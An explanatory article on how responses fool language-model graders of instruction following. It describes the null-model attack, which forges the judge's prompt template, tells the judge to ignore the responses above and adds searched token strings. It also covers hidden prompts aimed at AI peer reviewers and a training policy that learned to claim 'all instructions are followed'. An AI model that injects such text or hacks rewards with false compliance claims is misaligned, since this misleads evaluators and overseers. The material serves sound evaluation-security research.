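# How responses can fool automatic graders of instruction following

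## How language models grade instruction following

Instruction following is a language model's ability to produce what a request asks for, within the limits the request sets. Users set some of these limits, such as "in under 100 words", and developers set others in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions placed before anything the user types. Companies and researchers measure this ability on thousands of responses at a time, and training a model to improve at it requires far more. Reading them all by hand would be slow and expensive, so automatic procedures called graders score most of them. Some graders are ordinary computer programs, but most are now language models, which are called judges when used this way.

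### Forms of grading

Suppose a bakery runs a chatbot whose system prompt contains three instructions: answer in at most three sentences, never quote a price, and end with the shop's phone number. A customer asks whether the shop sells gluten-free bread.

The judge can read a question with two responses and pick the better one or declare a tie. One response might confirm in two sentences that the bread is on sale on Fridays and close with the phone number. The other takes two paragraphs to say the same thing, adds that a loaf costs six dollars, and also closes with the number. The judge should pick the short one, but the order of the responses can affect its verdict. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. Claude-v1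 did so in only 24%, mostly because it favoured whichever answer came first. Benchmark designers therefore tend to run each comparison twice with the order swapped, or to randomise the order.

A judge model can score a response from 1 to 10 without comparing it to another. The long answer about bread might get a 6 because it was correct and friendly but broke two instructions. Scoring takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair when there are many models to rank, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. However, two good responses that differ slightly may get the same score, and Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute scores can shift when the judge model changes.

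A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria that someone writes in advance for a specific prompt, and the judge answers them one by one. Here the criteria are whether the response has three sentences or fewer, leaves out prices, and ends with the phone number. The long response fails the first two and meets the third.

When a question has a known answer, the judge can also receive that answer. If the customer asks how many rolls are in three boxes of a dozen, the reference answer is 36, and the judge only has to decide whether a response of "three dozen" matches it. Most requests about tone, style or content have no single right answer, so grading against a reference answer covers only part of instruction following.

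A program could check the bakery's sentence limit and phone number without a language model. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts that uses 25 types of such instructions, including word counts, required keywords and a ban on commas. A naive text match can wrongly fail a response, such as an email that ends with the required postscript in bold type. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a strict score and a loose one, which passes a response if any of eight versions of it passes, including versions with the bold marks or the first line removed. They concede that the loose score also passes some responses that break the instructions, such as an answer that meets the word limit only after its first line is removed.

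IFEval has since become too easy. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) report that some models with only two billion parameters score above 80% on it, which they attribute to overfitting to its 25 instruction types. Their replacement, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, one of which requires two declarative sentences for every question. Leading models at the time scored below 50% on it. A program check gives the same result every time and isn't affected by persuasive wording, but it doesn't test whether the response answers the request.

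### What the judge's prompt contains

A judge is usually a general-purpose language model with a prompt that describes the job. Zheng and colleagues published their prompts in full. To compare two responses, they tell the model to act as an impartial judge. They list what to consider (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail) and tell it not to favour a response for its position, its length or the name of the assistant. They ask for a short explanation and then a verdict in a fixed format, so that a script can extract it. The user's question and the two responses follow these instructions, each between plain-text lines that mark its start and end. Between those lines, the script pastes whatever the models wrote.

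*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) still uses this layout. Its prompt for grading one criterion at a time contains a role, the question, the response, the criterion and the guidelines. The criterion and guidelines come after the response, so the judge processes the response before the rules for assessing it.

The judge receives the grading instructions and the response as one sequence of text. A human examiner has the marking scheme on a separate sheet from the candidate's paper, and would treat a note in the margin reading "full marks" as part of the paper. For the judge, only a few lines of ordinary text separate the instructions from the response, and any response can contain lines that look like them. The judge has to have learned to keep the two apart, and may do so imperfectly.

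A response can therefore affect its own score in two ways: by doing the task or by influencing the judge. Judge-targeted output is text that affects the score in the second way, for example by imitating the layout of the prompt or stating that the response meets every requirement. It can be unintentional, since a wrong answer that looks plausible can also mislead a judge, as the maths example below illustrates.

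### Win rates, passes and error rates

Benchmarks combine pairwise verdicts into a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers a model's response to that of a fixed reference model. A model compared with itself gets 50%. Some benchmarks ask the judge for a probability instead of a choice and average the probabilities.

Win rates have a known flaw, which is that judges like long responses. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured it by asking the same GPT-4 model to be either concise or as detailed as possible. Its win rate on the benchmark AlpacaEval went from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their remedy was a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference for model *m* over reference model *b* on instruction *x* from three terms:

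$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \text{logistic}\Big( (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta \text{length}}{\text{sd}(\Delta \text{length})}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x \Big)$$

The first term represents the general quality of the two models, the second the difference in length between their responses, and the third the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over all instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of the win rate if both responses were equally long. With this correction, the same two prompts moved the model only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The method removes one known bias, but the effect of anything else in the responses that consistently sways the judge can still be included in the quality term.

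One way to combine a judge's verdicts on a rubric is the all-or-nothing rule, under which a response passes only if the judge marks every criterion as met. A model that meets each of ten criteria 95% of the time, independently, would pass on only about 60% of prompts. If a response misses just one criterion, a mistaken "yes" on that criterion makes it pass.

The false-positive rate measures this kind of mistake. It is the share of failing responses, or of unmet criteria, that a grader marks as passing. Papers more often report agreement, the share of the grader's verdicts that match people's, but a grader can have high agreement and still have a high false-positive rate. For example, if 90% of the criteria in a set of responses are met, a grader that always answers "yes" will agree with people 90% of the time but have a false-positive rate of 100%.

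Rare kinds of response cause the same problem less obviously. If 950 of 1,000 responses are ordinary and 50 are strange and wrong, a judge that agrees with people on 90% of the ordinary ones and passes 45 of the strange ones still has an overall agreement of 86%. Judging every strange response correctly would raise that only to 90.5%. The agreement figure alone therefore gives little reason to suspect a false-positive rate of 90% on the strange responses.

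Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, leaving out ties, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. But on ten maths questions, each judged twice with the order of the two answers swapped, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. The wrong answers in the prompt misled it, even though it could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately. Failures fell to 6 when it was told to solve each problem before grading, but it often copied errors from the answers it was grading. They fell to 3 when it solved each problem in a separate session and its solution was added to the grading prompt as a reference.

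Padding gave a similar result. The researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and inserted a reworded copy of the list, which added no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in 2. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 agreed with the voters 83% and 84% of the time, again excluding ties.

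These tests are small and the judges are old, but the statistical point still holds because agreement always describes a judge on a particular sample of responses. GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from 70%, when the two models being compared were close in ability, to nearly 100% when they were far apart. *RubricEval* (2026) tests judges against human labels on each criterion. This is closer to what a rubric benchmark needs, but the accuracy figures are still averages over the responses in the set. Anyone who knows a judge's error rates can use them to correct a reported score, provided the rates also hold for the new responses.

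### How a score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes responses, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. The score is called the reward, and a judge that supplies it is called a training judge (papers also use "verifier" or "reward model").

Developers can use the verdict directly as a reward. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) give a response a reward of 1 if it meets every criterion in its rubric and 0 otherwise. Developers can also train a separate model to predict a judge's preferences, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did for its model R1 (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). An earlier DeepSeek model compared each pair of responses four times, with the two responses in random order. The company kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner, balanced the lengths of winners and losers,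 and trained a reward model on the result.

A widely used algorithm for the learning step is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods trained a second large network to estimate how well the policy should be expected to do on a prompt. GRPO estimates this from a group of responses instead:

1. The policy writes *G* responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, R1 used 16.
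2. The grader gives each one a reward, *r*₁ to *r*_G.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the average of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. The result, *A*ᵢ, is the advantage of response *i*. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and responses with a negative advantage less probable. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model keep the changes gradual.

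The formula can amplify a judge's mistakes. Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the group has 16 responses. If eight pass, each of them has an advantage of 1. If only one passes, its advantage is about 3.9. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. So if every honest attempt at a hard prompt fails and one response passes by misleading the judge, training strongly reinforces that response. In the basic form of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same advantage, so the algorithm can't single out a sentence that misled the judge. But over many groups, a sentence that keeps appearing in passing responses becomes more common.

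Raising the reward in this way without getting better at the task it stands for is called reward hacking, and it doesn't require intent. It makes an agreement figure less reliable, because people measured agreement on one set of responses and the policy then produces another, with more of whatever the judge wrongly accepts. DeepSeek used rule-based rewards, such as answer matching and test cases, for maths, code and logic because it had seen policies exploit neural reward models in large-scale training. In the last stage of R1's training, it used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

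### The benchmarks

Three benchmarks graded by language models dominated in 2023 and 2024. Zheng and colleagues published one of them, MT-Bench, in 2023. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay and maths, and each question has a follow-up. GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10, and the tested model's result is the average of the 160 scores.

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot. In version 2.0, a GPT-4 Turbo model writes the reference responses, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares them with the tested model's responses. The main score is the length-controlled win rate.

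Arena-Hard-Auto has 500 prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 queries that users had sent to Chatbot Arena, sorted them into about 4,000 topics, and had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt for qualities such as specificity and complexity. They drew two prompts from each of 250 highly rated topics. For each prompt, the judge model first writes its own answer, then rates on a five-point scale whether the tested model's response or that of the reference model, GPT-4-0314, is better and by how much. It judges each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped, giving 1,000 verdicts per model at a cost of about $20.

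The argument for such benchmarks was that they reproduced human rankings cheaply. Dubois and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.98 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. But they calculated it from 38 Chatbot Arena models, all of which try to answer the question, so it is no evidence of how the judge would treat a response that makes no attempt to answer.

By 2026 instruction-following research had largely moved to program checks and rubrics. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, note that Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation site, measures instruction following with IFBench alone. For judge-graded tests they use the rubric benchmarks FollowBench, ComplexBench and AdvancedIF. Of AdvancedIF's 1,645 prompts, 507 are devoted to system prompts. *SEIF* (2026) also uses AgentIF, which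 has 707 instructions from real agent applications. These average 1,723 words and need both program checks and judges. *LIFT* (2026) lists ComplexConstraints, which has 10 to 40 expert-written criteria per prompt. SysBench tests whether models follow system messages.

The judges used in these tests vary a good deal. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) still grades FollowBench with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The benchmark *ComplexIF* (2026) spreads its constraints over several turns of a conversation and also examines how much a model's score depends on the choice of judge.

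## Constant responses that topped AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang et al., 2025) tested null models, programs that ignore the prompt and always return the same text, on AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench. The best of these texts had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for the best verified language model.

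### What the cheater knows

The study assumes a cheater who can send text to the judge through a commercial API and read the output, but can't inspect the judge's parameters. To make the task harder, the researchers also assumed that the cheater can't see the benchmark's prompts, so one text has to work on hundreds of unknown questions. The cheater does know the format of the judge's prompt, because the researchers used the official grading templates.

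GPT-4-1106-Preview, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, judged the responses on all three benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, it compared the null model's constant response with its own full answers. The MT-Bench scores cover only the first question in each pair.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues assumed, but did not measure, that human raters would give such responses a win rate of zero. The assumption is fairly safe because the responses contain nothing about the question, although a rater might occasionally prefer an irrelevant response to a harmful one. A human win rate of 1% or 2% would hardly change the result.

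### Persuasive texts

The researchers' first attempt, which used dozens of persuasive texts written by ChatGPT, failed. The paper lists 16 of them. Two order the judge to give a particular verdict. Most of the others praise the response for its clarity or depth, and some appeal to new evaluation standards or to guidelines from a "lead evaluator". One is a clear case of asserted compliance. It states that the response meets the criteria of accuracy, relevance and completeness, then asks for a high rating.

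The paper gives AlpacaEval results for four of them, with length-controlled win rates of 0.0%, 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.6%. The ticked list scored highest. Evidently, GPT-4 Turbo did not rate responses highly just because they claimed to be good.

However, it was hard for a bare claim to win in this setting, because the judge saw a real answer to the same question beside it and only had to choose the better one. A judge that checks a single response against a list of criteria has no such comparison, and policies do learn to claim compliance when they train against such judges.

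The researchers also adapted three earlier methods of manipulating judges to the null-model setting. One used a language model to write manipulative text and reached 0.6%. The other two searched automatically for words or tokens that raised the score, and both reached 0.0%.

### Imitating the judge's prompt

The constant response that worked copies the layout of the judge's prompt. AlpacaEval's template contains an instruction, then two responses, each labeled with a single letter, and then a request for the label of the better one. Headings, brackets and quotation marks separate these parts.

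The successful text begins with characters like those that normally mark the end of a response, so the response seems to be over. It then includes an instruction to ignore the responses above, followed by a second comparison in the template's own format. This forged comparison consists of an instruction to output nothing and two blank responses. The real template then resumes with the question of which response is better. A judge that misidentifies where the response ended will apply that question to the forged comparison.

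How the null model wins from there depends on the order of the two responses:

- **Null model second.** The judge sees two identical blank responses and has no reason to prefer either. GPT-4 Turbo tended to pick whichever response came first, so the forged comparison puts the null model's label first.
- **Null model first.** The reference model's real answer now comes after the forged text and looks like part of the forged comparison. It is a long answer to a request for no output, so the judge rejects it in favour of the blank one. Position bias isn't needed here, since the judge is correctly applying the wrong instruction.

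Judging each pair of responses in both orders makes position bias help each side equally, but it doesn't protect against a text that wins in both orders for different reasons.

The win rate rose as the text imitated the template more closely. A rough version that left out most of the template's headings had a length-controlled win rate of 16.9%, a closer copy had 38.8%, and the full version had 76.8%. The researchers wrote all three by hand.

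They adapted the text to the other two templates. MT-Bench has no second response, so the forged part is a new question that contains no request, followed by a blank answer that the judge can rate as perfect. For Arena-Hard, the forged text includes an instruction to skip the step in which the judge first writes its own answer. That step might have helped, but it is also only an instruction in the judge's prompt.

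### Automated search

The researchers then improved the text by adding a string of tokens, which they found by random search. They took practice instructions from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and measured how likely the judge was to choose the null model on them. For a string *s* and practice prompts *x*₁ to *x*_N, the search tries to minimise

$$L(s) = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p(\text{judge chooses the null model} \mid x_j, s)$$

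Each step replaces one random token of the string with another random token and keeps the change if *L* does not go up. Because the sum runs over several prompts, the search favours strings that work on any question, though the result is gibberish to a human.

The search took little compute. For AlpacaEval it used 10 practice instructions and 384 steps, or at least 3,840 judgments. For MT-Bench it used 4 instructions and 64 steps. The search had to start from the forged comparison, because a search without it failed on AlpacaEval.

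The table compares the null models with the best results on each leaderboard before October 2024. AlpacaEval listed verified results separately from those submitted by the community.

| Entry | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best verified model | 57.5% | 51.3% | 82.6% | 8.96 |
| Best community submission | 78.5% | 77.6% | – | – |
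| Null model, hand-written text | 76.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
| Null model, after search | 86.5% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 9.55 |

"Topped" slightly overstates the Arena-Hard result. The null model's 95% confidence interval runs from 81.9% to 84.5% and the best model's from 80.7% to 84.6%, so the two were tied. On AlpacaEval's raw win rate, one community submission was slightly ahead of the null model. These exceptions hardly matter for the argument, because any score well above zero would have shown that the judge was grading something other than the answer.

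The researchers also attached their text to real answers from GPT-3.5. With two open-weight models as judges, the combination started from a higher win rate and ended above 90%. A dishonest developer would be more likely to try this version, because a real answer with something odd at the end would attract less attention than the null model's 805 identical responses.

### How length control helped the null model

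The length correction raised the hand-written text's score from 59.5% to 76.8% and that of the text found by search from 76.9% to 86.5%. Zheng, Pang and colleagues attribute the increases to the texts being short.

The correction offsets the judge's preference for long responses, so it raises the estimated win rate of a model that wins with short ones. This is reasonable for models that try to answer the question. In the leaderboard that Dubois and colleagues published with the method, Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4% because its answers were about a third shorter than the reference answers. But being short did not put the null model at a disadvantage. Its text won by replacing the comparison the judge was meant to make, and making it longer would not have made it a better answer.

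Dubois and colleagues had foreseen a related trick, in which a cheater cuts a model's poor responses to a few characters and leaves the good ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and remove their effect from the score. When they tried this on GPT-4's responses, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled one was 25.9%. They added a penalty that makes the regression attribute poor results to the model before attributing them to length. This lowered the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%, which was still more than three times the raw one.

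Both texts beat the best verified model on the raw win rate as well as the length-controlled one, so length control made the null model's lead look bigger but didn't create it.

### Other judges

The hand-written text worked much less well on judges the researchers had not designed it for. They tried it on AlpacaEval with four open-weight models as judges, then ran the search separately against each model. The figures are length-controlled win rates.

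| Judge | Hand-written text | After search | After search on the test prompts themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.8% | 86.5% | – |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.9% | 95.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.4% | 95.1% | 99.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.7% | 99.9% | – |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.1% | 95.3% | – |

The second column shows that one text's failure to fool a judge is weak evidence that the judge is hard to fool. The column doesn't show that the Llama-3 judges are easier to fool than GPT-4 Turbo, because the searches against them ran for 8,192 steps, over twenty times as many as for GPT-4 Turbo.

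High agreement with human annotators did not stop a judge from being fooled either. On AlpacaEval, Llama-3 70B agreed with the human majority on 68.8% of examples, slightly more than the 65.7% for individual human annotators. Yet with the right string of tokens in the response, the same judge rated a null model's response above GPT-4 Turbo's about 95% of the time.

The hand-written text fooled GPT-4 Turbo but almost none of the other models. The researchers guess that better instruction followers are easier to confuse because they are more likely to act on an instruction wherever it appears. To support this, they compared four OpenAI models as judges and found that models with higher AlpacaEval scores of their own were more likely to choose the null model.

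The evidence for this is thin. The researchers wrote the text for GPT-4-1106-Preview, which was also the most capable of the four models, so its result may only reflect how well the text fitted that model. Within the Llama-3 family, the larger model gave the text a lower win rate than the smaller one did, although the larger model was more likely to choose the null model in one of the two orders. A more capable model might also be better at recognising a forged prompt, and four models are too few to show which effect is stronger.

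The texts transferred poorly between judges. With GPT-3.5 as the judge instead of GPT-4 Turbo, the hand-written text's win rate fell from 76.8% to 13.5%, and the win rate of the text found by search fell from 86.5% to 0.4%. The search had evidently found something specific to GPT-4 Turbo. A benchmark could therefore catch such a text by regrading a sample of responses with an unrelated judge and looking for large disagreements. This would only work while the cheater didn't know about the second judge, since a search can target two judges at once.

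### Defences

Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested two defences in detail, and both failed.

The first was to keep the real grading template secret and publish only paraphrases of it. ChatGPT rewrote AlpacaEval's template in four ways, and the researchers ran their search on the rewritten versions with Llama-3 8B as the judge. The resulting text had a length-controlled win rate of 92.1% on the official template, compared with 95.4% when the search used that template.

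This test is weaker than it sounds because the four paraphrases changed the wording of the sentences but kept the headings, brackets and two labels that the text imitates. Keeping a very different layout secret, or changing the layout at random for every comparison, might work better. The study tested neither, and it ran the paraphrase test only on a small judge.

The other defence was a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and gibberish usually scores high. The researchers used GPT-2 to calculate it over windows of 32 tokens, so that a short burst of nonsense would stand out. They set the limit at the highest value among the reference model's responses, so that the filter would accept all of them. The hand-written text is mostly repeated punctuation and normal English, neither of which is especially hard to predict. It passed the filter,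 and its win rate stayed at 76.8%.

An appendix covers two more defenses. Reminding the judge in its prompt to prioritize the first instruction lowered the length-controlled win rate only to 62.5%. SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in a text, brought the null model down to 0.0% when it inserted random characters at a rate of 20%, because the forged layout no longer looked like the template. But the method also harms honest answers. Swapping just 1.25% of the characters in GPT-4o's responses lowered its win rate to almost zero.

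Simpler checks might have done better. A script could reject any response that contains the template's headings, or any model that gives the same response to every prompt. Either check would stop this null model, though the researchers point out that a cheater could use a language model to write subtler versions.

### Position bias in newer judges

The null model relied on position bias in one of the two orders. Judges from 2025 and 2026 vary widely in how much of it they have. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, gave 21 judges the MT-Bench comparisons in both orders and calculated

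$$\text{position bias} = \left| P(\text{first response wins}) - 0.5 \right|$$

An unbiased judge scores 0 and a judge that always picks the first response scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004. The highest scores were 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, for which one position won about 69% of the time. The researchers had predicted that three reasoning models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, would all score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, higher than the older GPT-4o at 0.045.

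Repeating a judgment doesn't reveal this bias, because a judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly consistent. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the most consistent judges in the study, with reliability above 0.95 when they judged the same pairs again.

The same study found that judges had almost no preference for longer responses. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was 0.011 or less for every judge. If that holds on other benchmarks, newer judges need less length correction, and the null model would lose the help that correction gave it.

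But a judge with low position bias can still be fooled by the null model. Norman and colleagues measured bias on ordinary pairs, where one response is usually better, whereas the forged comparison presents two identical blanks. A judge could show little position bias on ordinary pairs and still always pick the first blank. And when the null model's response comes first, position bias has no effect.

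### Tests of newer judges

No one seems to have published a rerun of the null-model text itself on judges from 2025 or 2026. The closest work is a broader assessment, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), which tested 15 kinds of manipulation and 8 defences. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports that the assessment covered 12 models, including reasoning models and models trained specifically as judges, and found weaknesses across all types. Simple manipulations worked surprisingly well for how little effort they took.

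The choice of grading template alone changed a judge's resistance by up to 40 percentage points. This suggests that template design matters, even though light paraphrasing failed. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* also describes a way to optimise templates for robustness, and the resulting template withstood several manipulations better than existing ones.

The assessment included Alibaba's PAI-Judge, a commercial product. The platform's internal defences stopped the usual manipulations, but a combination of two techniques got through and raised average sub-scores from about 1.5 to over 6.0.

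Newer judges can also be unstable when nobody is trying to fool them. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) made ordinary changes to judges' inputs, such as paraphrasing the text, and found no model that was robust to all of them. Judges did well on two safety benchmarks that mostly ask for yes-or-no verdicts. They did worse on Persuade, which asks for a score from 1 to 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 40% accurate there on paraphrased text. This instability doesn't prove that a judge can be manipulated, but it does mean the score depends on something besides the content.

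### Leaderboards

The null model appeared on a public leaderboard. In *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval* (xszheng2020, 2024), a request on the code-sharing site GitHub, Xiaosen Zheng asked AlpacaEval's maintainers to list it. Yann Dubois, a maintainer, first assumed that the team had optimised the text on AlpacaEval's own prompts and replied that he normally wouldn't accept such an entry. The researchers answered that they had not used the prompts and had followed the benchmark's rules. They argued that this made their entry more legitimate in this respect than some trained models with contaminated data, and suggested marking it as a security test.

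Dubois accepted the entry on October 23, 2024, on the conditions that its name include the word "adversarial" and that the text be in a separate file where people could find it. These conditions warned readers about this entry but did not prevent anyone from submitting a similar one without a label.

As of August 2026, *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for running such benchmarks, still lists AlpacaEval's default judge as GPT-4-1106-Preview, the model that the null-model text was written to fool.

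The second version of Arena-Hard uses newer reference models, and *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that its documentation names Gemini 2.5 as the official judge, with GPT-4.1 as an alternative. The benchmark still judges each pair in both orders, and the official setup adds a statistical correction for length and formatting. These measures address ordinary biases, but none of them checks whether a response contains an imitation of the judge's prompt. Any protection against such responses therefore has to come from the new judges.

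Benchmarks for AI agents, which complete tasks with software tools, have had a similar problem. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, April 2026) reported that a program built to exploit the tests scored 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving any tasks.

### Hidden text in scientific papers

The AlpacaEval entry was an open demonstration, but people have tried to influence AI graders secretly in academic peer review, where some reviewers now paste manuscripts into a language model for an assessment. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) documents preprints with concealed text addressed to such a model. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) puts their number at 18 and reports that the text was often white on a white background or too small to see. Ten contained only a request for a positive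 review, and three a request for a recommendation to accept. Others combined such requests or listed strengths for the review to mention.

These hidden instructions are plain orders and flattery, much like the texts that won under 1% on AlpacaEval, but they can work better on AI reviewers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites controlled studies in which hidden instructions raised ratings and reduced the number of weaknesses that AI reviewers reported, although some models were far less affected than others. The instructions may work better here because they come with a real paper that might deserve a decent review anyway, and because the reviewing model usually has no rival paper to compare it with.

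Hidden text is also the easiest form to detect, because selecting all the text on the page reveals it. Rewording is harder to object to. In one experiment that the overview describes, rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. In another, AI reviewers gave favourable assessments to AI-written manuscripts that reported no real experiments.

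## Responses that claim every instruction was followed

People wrote the null-model texts and the hidden prompts to sway a judge, but reinforcement learning can produce similar text without anyone writing it. At Meta, He and colleagues saw this while training a model to follow instructions. The model began adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the training judge gave it credit for them.

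### AdvancedIF and RIFL

This work produced AdvancedIF, a benchmark of 1,645 dialogues. Annotators from the data company Surge wrote the prompts and, for each one, a rubric of up to 20 criteria that apply to the final turn. They kept only prompts on which a language model had failed to follow the instructions.

| Category | Dialogues | Average criteria | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex instructions in one message | 402 | 7.44 | 1.00 |
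| Instructions carried over from earlier turns | 736 | 6.08 | 7.69 |
| System-prompt steerability | 507 | 9.81 | 11.21 |

The system prompts in the third category set rules for tone, length, formatting, language, safety and product settings such as voice. These dialogues have the longest rubrics and average 11 turns, so the response often has to follow instructions from much earlier in the conversation.

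The benchmark's judge is o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. Its prompt contains the conversation, the response, the whole rubric, and instructions to answer each criterion and then give an overall yes or no.

AdvancedIF uses the all-or-nothing rule, so a single mistaken "yes" can turn a fail into a pass. Llama 4 Maverick passed 42.4% of the system-prompt dialogues before He and colleagues trained it further. If every rubric had ten criteria and misses were independent, about two thirds of its failing responses would have needed only one mistaken "yes" to pass.

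The training method, RIFL (Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning), uses the same all-or-nothing grading as a reward. A fine-tuned model writes a rubric for each training prompt, and a training judge checks the policy's response against it using the benchmark's prompt template. In early experiments, the policy earned undeserved rewards by claiming to have followed every instruction, with lines such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!"

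### How training selects the claim

Nobody asked for these lines, and the policy did not have to know anything about the judge. He and colleagues did not trace how the lines spread, but the usual workings of reinforcement learning are enough to explain it:

1. **The line appears by chance.** Chat models occasionally comment on their own answers. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, found an explicit claim of compliance in 1 of 541 responses from an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before they trained it further.
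2. **The judge passes a few responses it would otherwise have failed.** The line doesn't have to work every time.
3. **The algorithm reinforces the whole response.** That includes the claim.
4. **The line turns up more often.** Training then has more chances to reinforce it.

A simplified calculation with GRPO shows how small an effect is enough. Suppose that a share *q* of the responses to a prompt contain the line, that they pass with probability *p*₁ while the others pass with probability *p*₀, and that σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The average advantage of a response with the line is then

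$$\bar{A}_{\text{line}} = \frac{(1-q)(p_1 - p_0)}{\sigma}$$

This average advantage is positive whenever the line raises the chance of passing. If one response in 16 contains the line, and the line raises that chance from 20% to 30%, the average advantage is about 0.23. The advantage shrinks towards zero as *q* approaches 1, because a line that appears in every response no longer distinguishes any of them. But it doesn't turn negative, so the line stays in the responses.

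Claims of compliance can be slow to spread at first, because if one response in 541 contains such a claim, only about 3% of groups of 16 will include one. Once the claim is common enough, it has an advantage over honest improvement because it can go at the end of any response, whereas learning to count exclamation marks helps only on prompts that limit them.

### A better judge and two extra criteria

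RIFL's first remedy was a better judge for use in training. Expert annotators marked each criterion as met or unmet in model responses and explained why. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick to imitate these verdicts on about 5,000 prompts. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, with a reward equal to the share of criteria on which it agreed with the annotator.

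Agreement with people, measured as an F1 score, rose from 0.515 for the original model to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second, compared with 0.723 for o3-mini on the same test. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the cases a grader picks out that are right) and recall (the share of the cases it should pick out that it does). He and colleagues don't specify whether the cases to pick out are met or unmet criteria, and they don't report a false-positive rate. They also don't report how many of the test responses contained claims of compliance, so we can't tell from the higher F1 whether the grader became harder to fool with such claims.

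The second remedy added two criteria to every training rubric. The response must be clean, without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and complete, with no cut-off last sentence. Missing any one criterion brings the reward to zero, so a response that convinces the judge it followed an instruction gains nothing if the judge then objects to its self-evaluation. This remedy still depends on the judge, but noticing a self-evaluation is probably easier than checking ten instructions. The phrase "very verbose" may allow short claims.

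He and colleagues write that the added criteria fully addressed the problem in their experiments. Their evidence is qualitative. They report no rate of self-praising responses before or after either remedy and illustrate each remedy with a single prompt.

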